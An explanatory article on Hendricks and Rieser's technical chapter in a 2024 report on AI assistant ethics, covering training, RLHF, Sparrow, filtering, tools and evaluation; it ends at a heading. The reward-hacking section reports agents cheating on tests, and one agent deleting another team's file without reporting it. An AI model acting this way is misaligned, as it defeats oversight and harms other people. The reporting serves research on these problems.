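# Lisa Anne Hendricks's Part in "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" (2024)

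## The report and the chapter Hendricks wrote

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" is a report on the ethical and social questions that AI assistants raise. Google DeepMind published it in April 2024 with outside partners, including the University of Edinburgh. It has 57 authors and is more than 200 pages long, not counting the bibliography. Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling led the work. Lisa Anne Hendricks, who researches language models at DeepMind, is the fourth author. She and Verena Rieser wrote the chapter that explains the technology.

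The twenty chapters fall into six parts. Part I is an introduction, and Part II covers what an assistant is, how the technology works and what forms it could take. Part III covers value alignment (getting an AI system to act on the right goals and values), well-being, safety and malicious use. Part IV is about the individual user, with chapters on manipulation, human-like design, relationships, trust and privacy. Part V is about society as a whole, with chapters on cooperation, access, misinformation, jobs, the environment and the evaluation of assistants. Part VI concludes the report.

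Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because many of the assistants in question did not yet exist, and the three argue that anyone who waits for certainty will probably act too late. They tie their speculation to evidence about the technology, how people use it and the society around it. They admit that the report cannot foresee every risk, that it is likely to have blind spots because subject experts did most of the writing, and that studies involving the public would have added to it. A forecast made this way depends heavily on its account of the technology, which is mostly in Chapter 3. The reading guide recommends that chapter to anyone without a background in language models before they read the ethical chapters.

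### What counts as an assistant

In Chapter 2, Keeling, Gabriel and five colleagues define an AI assistant as an artificial agent that people address in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in one or more areas of life, in line with what that user expects. In their running example, a user asks the assistant to book a restaurant table in the evening. The assistant asks about cuisine, place and time, checks the user's calendar, searches the web and presents options. It then fills in and submits the form on the restaurant's website.

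That errand illustrates each element of the definition. The assistant is an *agent* because it takes in information and acts on it towards a goal, whereas a calculator or a translation program follows a fixed routine. Keeling and colleagues do not claim that it has beliefs or desires. The assistant uses its *natural language interface* to ask questions as well as take orders. Acting *on the user's behalf* means that it has bounded autonomy. It may choose how to get the table, but the dinner is the user's goal, and the assistant should not pursue goals of its own. Its *domain* may be as narrow as office administration or broad enough to include education and financial planning. Meeting the user's *expectations* takes more than following the instruction. Someone who requested a table would not expect the assistant to pay a large deposit without asking, so it should find another way or check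 first.

The definition is functional, so it depends on what the developers intend the system to do, even if the system does something else in practice. An assistant that sends an email its user would never have approved is therefore still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. A definition based on capability would exclude that system just when the ethical questions arise. The drawback is that two identical programs could be classified differently if their developers intended different things. Keeling and colleagues also leave moral requirements out of the definition, because people reasonably disagree about what a good assistant would be. They add that probably only systems built on large language models will have the command of language they have in mind.

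### Who wrote what

Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling wrote the executive summary, the introduction and the conclusion. Hendricks co-wrote two chapters: Chapter 3, "Technical Foundations", with Rieser, and Chapter 19, "Evaluation", as third of ten authors after Laura Weidinger and Maribeth Rauh. Other people wrote the chapters on alignment, safety, trust, privacy, cooperation, access, misinformation, the economy and the environment, so those chapters aren't evidence of what Hendricks thinks.

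Hendricks had already worked on both building language models and studying their dangers. With Weidinger, Rauh, Gabriel and others, Hendricks co-wrote *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), which presented DeepMind's Gopher model. Hendricks also co-wrote *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Gopher's successor, Chinchilla. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) catalogues 21 risks. Hendricks wrote it with Weidinger, Gabriel and twenty others, and it appeared in December 2021, the same month as the Gopher paper.

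People other than Hendricks presented the report to the public. Gabriel and Manzini (2024) announced it on DeepMind's website on 19 April in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, and Gabriel and Shannon Vallor, a professor at Edinburgh, were the guests in Tech Policy Press's *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*. The evidence for Hendricks's view is therefore the text of the two chapters, but both are joint work, so no one can tell who wrote which sentences.

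### Predicting the next word

Hendricks and Rieser begin with "spoken dialogue systems", assistants that predate today's language models. Most did a single job, such as booking restaurants. Some could plan, but they relied largely on handwritten templates and rules to speak. Foundation models removed that limit. They learn from broad data, and developers can adapt them to many uses. The chapter concentrates on large language models, which are foundation models that learn from text.

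Training starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Gopher's vocabulary had 32,000 of them. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole, which Rae and colleagues write as a chain:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

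Nobody has to label anything, because the document itself supplies the right answer at every step. Researchers call this self-supervised training.

Hendricks and Rieser illustrate next-word prediction with the phrase "Someone opened the…", which could end with "door" or "chair". Suppose that a half-trained model gives "door" a probability of 0.60, "window" 0.20, "box" 0.15 and "chair" 0.05 (the numbers are invented). If the next word in the document is "door", the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.60, about 0.51. If it is "chair", the penalty is about 3.0. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows in the text. Hendricks and Rieser write that a language model is designed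 to replicate the distribution of its training data.

The model gives each possible next word a probability, and a separate rule then picks one. The simplest rule takes the most likely word, which here is "door" every time. Drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities gives "chair" one time in twenty. Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), used a compromise called nucleus sampling, with a cut-off of 0.8. This method keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to 0.8 and discards the rest. In the example, it keeps "door" and "window" and rescales their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The chosen word is added to the text, and the model computes a new list for the next position. The same model can therefore answer the same question in different ways, and how much its answers vary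 depends partly on a setting outside the model.

This process does not train the model for a particular task. Rae and colleagues concede that next-word prediction only approximates any particular goal, since the model learns to predict everything in a text, including the parts nobody cares about. Hendricks and Rieser write that language models "are not designed to perform tasks". Under the functional definition in Chapter 2, a freshly trained language model is therefore not an assistant until someone turns it into one.

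### How much text: the Chinchilla figure

Hendricks and Rieser illustrate the scale of training by stating that Chinchilla learned from 500 billion data points and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, from 300 billion. The GPT-3 figure is right, but Hoffmann and colleagues, Hendricks among them, trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly three times the number given. A different unit cannot explain the gap, since the GPT-3 figure is also in tokens. Someone may have copied the wrong number from the abstract of the Chinchilla paper, which gives "5 to 500 billion tokens" as the range for the smaller models the researchers tested, though nothing proves it.

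It is an unlucky number to get wrong, because the amount of text was the whole point of the Chinchilla paper. The computation needed to train a model is roughly six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). On a fixed budget, then, a developer who doubles the size of the model must halve the text. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know which split gives the best predictions. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the answer in three ways. They traced the lowest penalty that any model reached for each amount of computation. They fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each, which produced a clear valley with the best size at the bottom. And they fitted a formula to all the results:

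L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average penalty. E is the part that even a perfect predictor would incur, because language is not fully predictable. The middle term is the penalty added by having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty added by training on too little text.

All three methods gave nearly the same result. The best model size is proportional to the computing budget raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, and the best amount of text to the budget raised to the power 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54. With ten times the computation, a developer should make both the model and the text about three times larger. For the same increase, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier work's training schedule, which was the same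 for every model and made short training runs look less effective than they could be.

Chinchilla tested the new rule. It used as much computing as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

Later developers have far exceeded the Chinchilla ratio. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained its Llama 3 70B model on 15 trillion tokens. The table gives the ratio for each model and shows how the slip in Chapter 3 changes Chinchilla's.

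| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 2 |
| Chinchilla, as Hendricks and Rieser give it | 70 billion | 500 billion | about 7 |
| Chinchilla, as Hoffmann and colleagues give it | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | about 214 |

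Hendricks and Rieser cite the Chinchilla paper in the same sentence for the finding that models of different sizes have optimal amounts of data. That is a fair summary, but it needs a condition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a developer who wants the lowest penalty from a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users also pays to run the model at every request, so a smaller model trained for longer can cost it less overall. No ethical argument in Chapter 3 depends on the wrong figure, but the figure understates how much text goes into a model, and that amount matters for the chapter's next problem, which is what the text contains.

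### Filtering the text

To train Gopher, for example, Rae and colleagues assembled 2.35 billion documents, about 10.5 terabytes of web pages, books, news and code. Their software removed low-quality and repetitive text, near-duplicates, and documents that overlapped heavily with the tests the team planned to run. The successive stages of cleaning improved the model's performance, but harmful content remained in the training set.

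No team can read billions of documents, so the filter has to be a rule or another model, and it will sometimes keep harmful text and sometimes remove acceptable text. Hendricks and Rieser mention both mistakes. Without good filters, pornographic and other offensive language gets into the data, and a model trained to reproduce that data will have some probability of generating it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* likewise attributes unfair and toxic output largely to training text that contains harmful language and overrepresents some social identities.

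A badly made filter can exclude marginalised groups by marking their dialects, words or concerns as toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) offers an explanation. In the data that detoxification methods rely on, toxicity labels correlate with African American English and with mentions of minority identities, so the methods steer a model away from both. The paper tested models that had already been trained on web text, so it is indirect evidence about filtering the text before training. On filtering, Hendricks and Rieser rely on work by Dodge and colleagues from 2021. Still, the explanation extends easily to filtering. If a filter discards most of what people write in a dialect, the model sees few examples of which words follow which in that dialect and will predict them badly for the people who speak it.

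Tightening the filter to keep out more abuse also excludes more speakers, so a developer can reduce both errors only with a filter that judges better. Larger models may help, because Rae and colleagues found that they recognise toxic text more accurately, but the same study found that they are also more likely to respond to a toxic prompt with toxic text. Hendricks and Rieser accept that choices about training data affect the risks of any assistant that developers later build on the model. They leave open whether the model should have to meet the same ethical requirements as the assistant.

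## How a language model is trained to behave as an assistant

A model that only predicts the next word won't necessarily answer a question. Given "Can you book me a table for Friday?", it might add a second question, because one question often follows another in its training text. Hendricks and Rieser describe several ways of turning such a model into an assistant, from giving it a page of instructions to training it further on people's judgements.

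### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest method is prompting, in which the developer puts instructions or a sample dialogue before the user's message and the model continues the text, with its parameters unchanged. DeepMind made the first version of its Sparrow agent this way. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, the team wrote a conversation between a user and a well-behaved agent, and Chinchilla continued each new dialogue in the agent's role. A prompt takes little effort to write and revise, but it can only draw on what the model has already learned.

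In fine-tuning, the developer changes the model's parameters by continuing the next-word training on a collection of good conversations, which makes similar replies more probable. The Sparrow team used replies that raters had preferred and that broke no rules. But a good example doesn't show how much worse another reply would have been, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The more advanced methods rely on people's choices between answers.

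### Reward models and RLHF

A rater reads a request with two or more answers and picks the best. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Hendricks and Rieser give no formulas, but the standard one for two answers is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose that in answer A to the restaurant request, the assistant asks what time and for how many people, while in answer B it reports a booking that does not exist. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference of 1.5 corresponds to a prediction that 82% of raters will choose A. When a rater chooses A, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.82, about 0.20. When a rater chooses B, the penalty is about 1.70. Only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5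 would give the same prediction.

A developer can use the reward model without touching the assistant's parameters. The assistant drafts several answers, and the program rejects all but the one with the highest score. Every reply then costs several times as much computing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, moves that cost into training by making high-scoring answers more probable in the first place. Its usual objective is:

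maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the request and y the answer, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the answers that π gives. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The Sparrow team included this penalty because training without it can reduce the model's output to a single high-scoring reply. The penalty also keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text that raters have judged, where the reward model is most likely to be right.

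In the restaurant example, suppose A and B are the only possible answers, the model starts with a 20% chance of giving A, and β is 1.

| Chance of answer A | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no change) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 53% | 1.29 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

The best result is 53%, so the trained model would still invent a booking almost half the time. With β at 0.5 the best chance of A rises to 83%, and with β at 0.1 it is close to 100%. A lower β therefore gives the developer more of the answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

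Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Hendricks and Rieser attribute to Bai and colleagues (2022), uses a model's judgments instead. The developer writes a constitution, which is a set of principles of good and bad behaviour, and the model judges whether the assistant has followed them. People still choose the principles but no longer check each case, so any bias in the judging model passes into the assistant. Whichever method a developer uses, prompts known as jailbreaks can still get around the safeguards.

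### The Sparrow experiment

Hendricks was one of the researchers behind Sparrow, an agent that dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. The team broke good behaviour down into 23 short rules, such as bans on giving financial advice and claiming to have feelings. Paid raters compared several possible replies and chose the best. In a separate task, they received a single rule and tried to make the agent break it.

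The team used the two sets of judgements to train two kinds of reward model, one to predict which reply people would prefer and the other to estimate the probability that a dialogue broke a given rule. They then used reinforcement learning to train Sparrow to score well with both. The training dialogues began with ordinary questions, conversations with raters, or hostile questions that the team had prompted Chinchilla to write. The finished agent could also search Google. For each reply, it drafted eight candidates, four based on search results, and showed the user the one with the best combined score.

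Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do so. When it answered a factual question with evidence, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. A supported answer could still be false, because raters only had to compare it with a fragment of a web page, and the page could be wrong. In a small separate check, using questions from people who were not trying to trick Sparrow, members of the team looked up the facts themselves and rated around 80% of its answers true or mostly true.

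Hendricks and Rieser write that a model trained on human feedback is often less harmful than one that has only had fine-tuning or rejection of bad outputs. Sparrow got its best results on both preference and rule-breaking when the team combined reinforcement learning with a choice among eight drafts. On supported answers, however, much of the improvement came from choosing among drafts, which raised the fine-tuned model's score from 57% to 76%. The reinforcement-learning version scored 78%, which is within the margin of error of 76%.

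The experiment also showed a conflict between pleasing raters and obeying rules. When the team trained a version on preferences alone, raters liked its replies much more than the prompted model's, but it broke more rules. Even the full training did not help with the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. The team suggests this was because it had gathered less data on these rules, to protect the raters' well-being, because many of the raters who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, and because Google searches often returned a convincing page supporting a reply that broke one.

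### Reward hacking

All these methods train the assistant to improve a score, and the score can be wrong. Hendricks and Rieser give the example of a hate speech classifier. Like the text filters described earlier, it may treat words that name identities as signs of hate and flag harmless sentences that contain them. An assistant trained against this classifier can also "hack" it by producing hate speech that avoids those words.

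*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), which Hendricks also co-authored, had already documented the false alarms. The team used Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, both to filter a model's training text and to score its outputs. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the outputs that the classifier rated as probably toxic contained the word "gay". After strong detoxification, human raters found that most of the outputs with high toxicity scores were not toxic at all, so a lower score was no longer good evidence of less toxic text.

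For some tasks, developers don't need a learned reward model. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run tests on a piece of code, and the outcome serves as the reward. Identity words don't bias such a check, but it covers only what its author thought to test, so code that just prints the expected outputs can pass the tests without solving the problem.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how readily current models exploit such gaps, in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. An agent can therefore pick up the behaviour from its instructions and surroundings, without further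 training.

Unnoticed cheating is a particular problem in training, because training rewards it like honest work. Meta's HackBench tests whether models can find cheating in the logs of AI research agents. It consists of 169 logs with an average of 264 commands each, typically only one of which is a cheat (杨, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, 2026). The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of cheats found with the share of alarms that are correct. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in its tasks so that a program can check whether an agent has used one, but cheats that don't use a planted loophole remain hard to find.

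In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The gap is wider across all 20 models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

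Gray Swan calls this test "Reward Hacking", but it covers more than Hendricks and Rieser's problem. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent did not necessarily learn this harmful shortcut by exploiting a faulty reward in training. The figures show how often agents take shortcuts, which is related to reward hacking but does not measure it directly.

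Even so, training seems to have a large effect. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that every model it examined attempted to cheat on tests of hacking skill. Cheating had no clear relationship with capability, and the institute concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape it. If so, a developer can reduce cheating without making the model less able, and Gray Swan's low figures for some of the strongest models fit that view. Hendricks and Rieser were right to treat reward hacking as an open problem in 2024, and it has since spread beyond the text assistants write to the actions they take.

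### What detoxification costs

A training method can improve a model on one measure and make it worse on others. Hendricks and Rieser warn that adaptation may make a model's output less diverse. They cite two 2021 studies in which models became less toxic but also worse at predicting text associated with particular groups.

Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and further versions on filtered copies of that text. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. To measure toxicity, the team gave each model the openings of toxic passages and sampled 25 continuations of each opening. The chance that the classifier judged at least one continuation toxic fell from 87% to 41%. Human raters also found the filtered model less toxic.

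Strict filtering made the model worse at predicting text, so that it did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its average penalty rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. The effect also varied across groups. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with penalties of 3.414 and 3.412. Afterwards it did worse on those about female actors, which shows that filtering can introduce a new bias. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

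*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* tests four detoxification methods on a medium-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2. One continued the model's training on non-toxic text, two steered its choice of words, and one generated ten outputs and kept the least toxic. Xu and colleagues measured the effect on non-toxic tweets by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in White-Aligned English, the study's term for the comparison dialect, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

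The original model's perplexity was already about three times higher on tweets in African-American English than on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. As the researchers increased the strength of the other steering method, the ratio rose to almost 400. That figure comes from an extreme setting, so it is weak evidence about a normal assistant. The test with human raters is more informative. Raters compared the models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets with those of the original GPT-2, and the detoxified models lost more quality on the tweets in African-American English, mainly because they changed the subject.

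Hendricks and Rieser call the general loss a form of "levelling down", because the models got worse at text about every group while the gaps between groups also grew. Their summary is accurate, but neither study used RLHF, and both used models far smaller than current assistants. The Sparrow experiment provides closer evidence. It used a bias score that runs from −1 to 1, with positive values for answers that reinforce stereotypes. On questions that could not be answered from the information given, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. Much of the increase seems to come from the trained model answering less often that it did not know. Sparrow had a rule against stereotypes, but the rule applied to individual replies, whereas this kind of bias appears only across many of them.

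### When raters disagree

Raters often disagree, and Hendricks and Rieser object to the usual practice of merging raters' answers into a single "truth". For example, 100 people might compare two replies to someone whose father has just died. Reply A begins with practical steps and reply B with sympathy, and 60 people prefer A. If the developer records only the majority verdict, the record shows A as the better reply and omits the 40 votes for B.

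Recording every vote preserves the split at first. The reward model learns a difference of 0.41 between the replies, which corresponds to a 60% preference for A. But RLHF can still erase the split. If the assistant starts out equally likely to give either reply, the objective above leads it to give A 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 0.1. A random 60/40 mix would not serve people well either, because the assistant would choose a reply without regard to who was asking. Only 52% of users would get the reply they prefer, compared with 60% if it always gave A. To do better, the assistant would need some way to find out what a particular user wants.

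How much it matters that some raters are outvoted depends on why they disagree with the rest. Hendricks and Rieser name three causes of disagreement: raters' personal backgrounds, tasks too difficult to judge correctly, and biases from the design of the rating task. Outvoting raters who have misread a medical question is sensible, but outvoting those who hold a different view of what is offensive makes the assistant less suitable for people like them.

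Asking raters clearer questions removes some of their disagreement. The Sparrow team asked raters whether a dialogue was harmful in general and, separately, whether it broke any specific rule about harm. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored 0.37 on the general question and 0.53 on the specific ones. This is still far from consensus, so someone must decide how to combine conflicting answers. In one comparison, the team counted a dialogue as rule-breaking if either of two raters thought so. If 40% of people object to a reply, this method would reject it 64% of the time, while a majority vote would accept it.

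Hendricks and Rieser list two kinds of alternative. Raters can discuss a case and try to agree on a judgement, which may clear up misunderstandings but could also pressure a minority to give way. Or developers can preserve the disagreement when they collect, model and evaluate the ratings, for instance by predicting the views of different groups separately. This keeps information that a vote would lose, but developers still have to decide whose view the assistant should act on, which the report discusses in its chapter on value alignment.

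### Testing mostly in English

Developers had tested these methods mainly on models that write English, a language with plenty of text and many available raters. Hendricks and Rieser therefore warn that the safeguards may be adequate only for some speakers. The detoxification studies have the same limit. Welbl and colleagues examined only English models and cautioned against extending their results to the world's more than 7,000 other languages. The classifier they used covered six of those languages.

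African-American English made up just 0.07% of the documents in Welbl and colleagues' web text, and their model predicted it much less well than White-Aligned English even before any filtering. A language with little text online starts at a similar disadvantage. If it also has few raters, the reward model must score answers in that language based largely on people's preferences about English answers. A developer could translate the rules quickly, but would still need speakers of the language to judge whether the assistant follows them.

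## Tools, planning and the testing of assistants

A language model only produces text, so it cannot book a table or check a calendar unless a developer connects it to software that can. Researchers call this tool use, and Hendricks and Rieser treat it as one of the things that turn a model into an assistant. Older dialogue systems looked things up in databases, and newer models can also learn when to use a tool, such as a calculator for a sum or a translation program for a sentence.

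### From text to action

The developer tells the model which tools it has and how to write a request to each. To call a tool, the model writes the request one token at a time, like the rest of its output. A separate program detects the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there.

Suppose a user asks on a Wednesday for a table for four on Friday at eight. The model sends Friday's date to the calendar program, which shows that the evening is free. The model then sends a search request and gets a list of restaurants. It chooses one and sends the name, date, time and number of guests to the booking service, which returns a confirmation number for the user.

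Errors can occur at any stage. The search may return an old page for a restaurant that has since closed. The booking service may return an error message that the model misreads as a success. A wrong date at the start is harder to catch. If the model takes Friday to be the 13th when it is the 12th, the calendar, the search and the booking service all work properly, and the user gets a genuine confirmation for Saturday. No tool reports a fault, so someone has to compare the date with the original request. The user can do this if the assistant asks them to confirm the details before it books.

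Tools can also prevent errors, since an assistant with a calculator does not have to guess at arithmetic. Hendricks and Rieser note that users may trust assistants more when they cite web pages, as Sparrow did, although those pages can be wrong. They also describe PaLM-E, a system in which a language model's output goes to a robot's controllers. The system could move objects on a table and find things in a kitchen, so an error in the model's text could cause the robot to make a wrong movement.

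### Planning in 2024 and now

An assistant has to plan which requests to make and in what order. In April 2024, Hendricks and Rieser judged that language models could do some planning and complex reasoning, but not with full competence. Models could solve mathematical problems in stages when prompted to think step by step, and they could help break a robot's task into subtasks. In a safety test, an early version of GPT-4 got past an obstacle only after researchers gave it hints. All these models needed a person to supply examples or prompts.

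METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how far agents can get without such help. Its main figure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, however fast the model works. METR estimates the horizon from a curve that can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 40 hours and β at 1 (both chosen for illustration), the model completes 50% of 40-hour tasks, 80% of 10-hour tasks and 99% of 24-minute tasks. Someone who needs an assistant to be right 99 times in 100 can therefore rely on it only for tasks much shorter than its horizon.

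Long tasks are scarce because METR needs to know how long each one takes a person. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal, who credits the news site The Information, adds that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year.

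The length of the time horizon is less certain than its trend. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as the task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Even 17 hours is far beyond what Hendricks and Rieser described, and their judgement no longer holds for long tasks whose results a program can check.

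It holds up better for work that requires judgement. METR's update included more open-ended tasks, and models did poorly on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can mark code during training, but nobody has an equally quick way to mark a research idea. Much of what people might want from an assistant, such as help with a career decision, is closer to a research idea than to code.

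### The dispute over emergence

Hendricks and Rieser warn that if planning improves suddenly, developers may not have time to make it safe. Their concern comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, no one can predict an emergent ability just by extending the trend from smaller models.

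Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If each step has the same chance of success and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
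|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

In a ten-step task, raising the success rate on each step from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a percentage point to the final score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24 points. A researcher who records only completed tasks therefore sees almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Recording each step shows steady progress and lets the researcher predict the jump. The jump still matters because a user whose assistant gets nine of the ten steps of a restaurant booking right may not have a table, and a criminal using an assistant for fraud may likewise fail because of one wrong step. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a reason to measure single steps for early warning, but it doesn't make a sudden gain in completed tasks less dangerous.

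METR's time horizon is an example of a scale that exaggerates jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, although it is also a tenfold increase.

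*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes that finer measures smooth out some jumps in ability but not others. One reason some jumps remain is chance in training. Developers start each training run from random numbers, and for some abilities the resulting models split into those that have the ability and those that do not. The average over many runs may rise smoothly even though a single run jumps. A developer who can afford only one run of a very large model could then estimate the odds that an ability will appear but could not be sure that it will. Hendricks and Rieser asked for measures that anticipate abilities. METR's steady doubling time shows that performance across many tasks can be forecast, but it does not show which particular ability will come next.

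### What a static benchmark misses

Researchers used to test dialogue systems by having people talk to them, but they now test language models mostly on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and Hendricks and Rieser expect them to remain useful for measuring specific abilities. But they object that a benchmark score doesn't always predict how useful a model will be to its users.

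Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, tested this directly. They compared three versions of GPT-3 with Jumbo, a model from AI21 Labs, on five tasks: conversation, quizzes, crosswords, summaries and metaphors. They recorded 1,015 interactions in English and measured the process as well as the result, including how many requests people made and whether they enjoyed the work.

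In the quiz, 342 people answered multiple-choice questions, half of them with help from one model and half without. They could rephrase a request as often as they liked. The researchers also put the same questions to each model alone. With help from TextDavinci, a large version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, people got 69% right. With the other three models, they got between 48% and 54%.

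The results differed by subject. On nutrition, a smaller model called TextBabbage did worst alone but helped users most. On US foreign policy, Jumbo did worst alone and Davinci, a version of GPT-3 without instruction training, did best, yet people scored higher with Jumbo's help than with Davinci's. Users also changed their methods as they went along, which a fixed list of questions cannot capture. They phrased fewer requests as questions and included the possible answers more often.

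In the crossword task, people rated TextDavinci as clearly more helpful than the other models, but it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles. On another puzzle, people did worse with both models trained to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues suggest that these models gave wrong answers so fluently that users mistook them for helpful ones. Neither satisfaction ratings alone nor a test of the model without users would have shown this gap between perceived help and accuracy.

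Lee and colleagues say that such reversals were in the minority, and the model that helped users most in the quiz overall was also the one they found most fluent and easiest to use. All four models are far weaker than current ones. The study therefore supports Hendricks and Rieser's careful claim that benchmarks "do not always match preferences" in interactive use, but it is not evidence that benchmark rankings are usually wrong.

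### Three layers of evaluation

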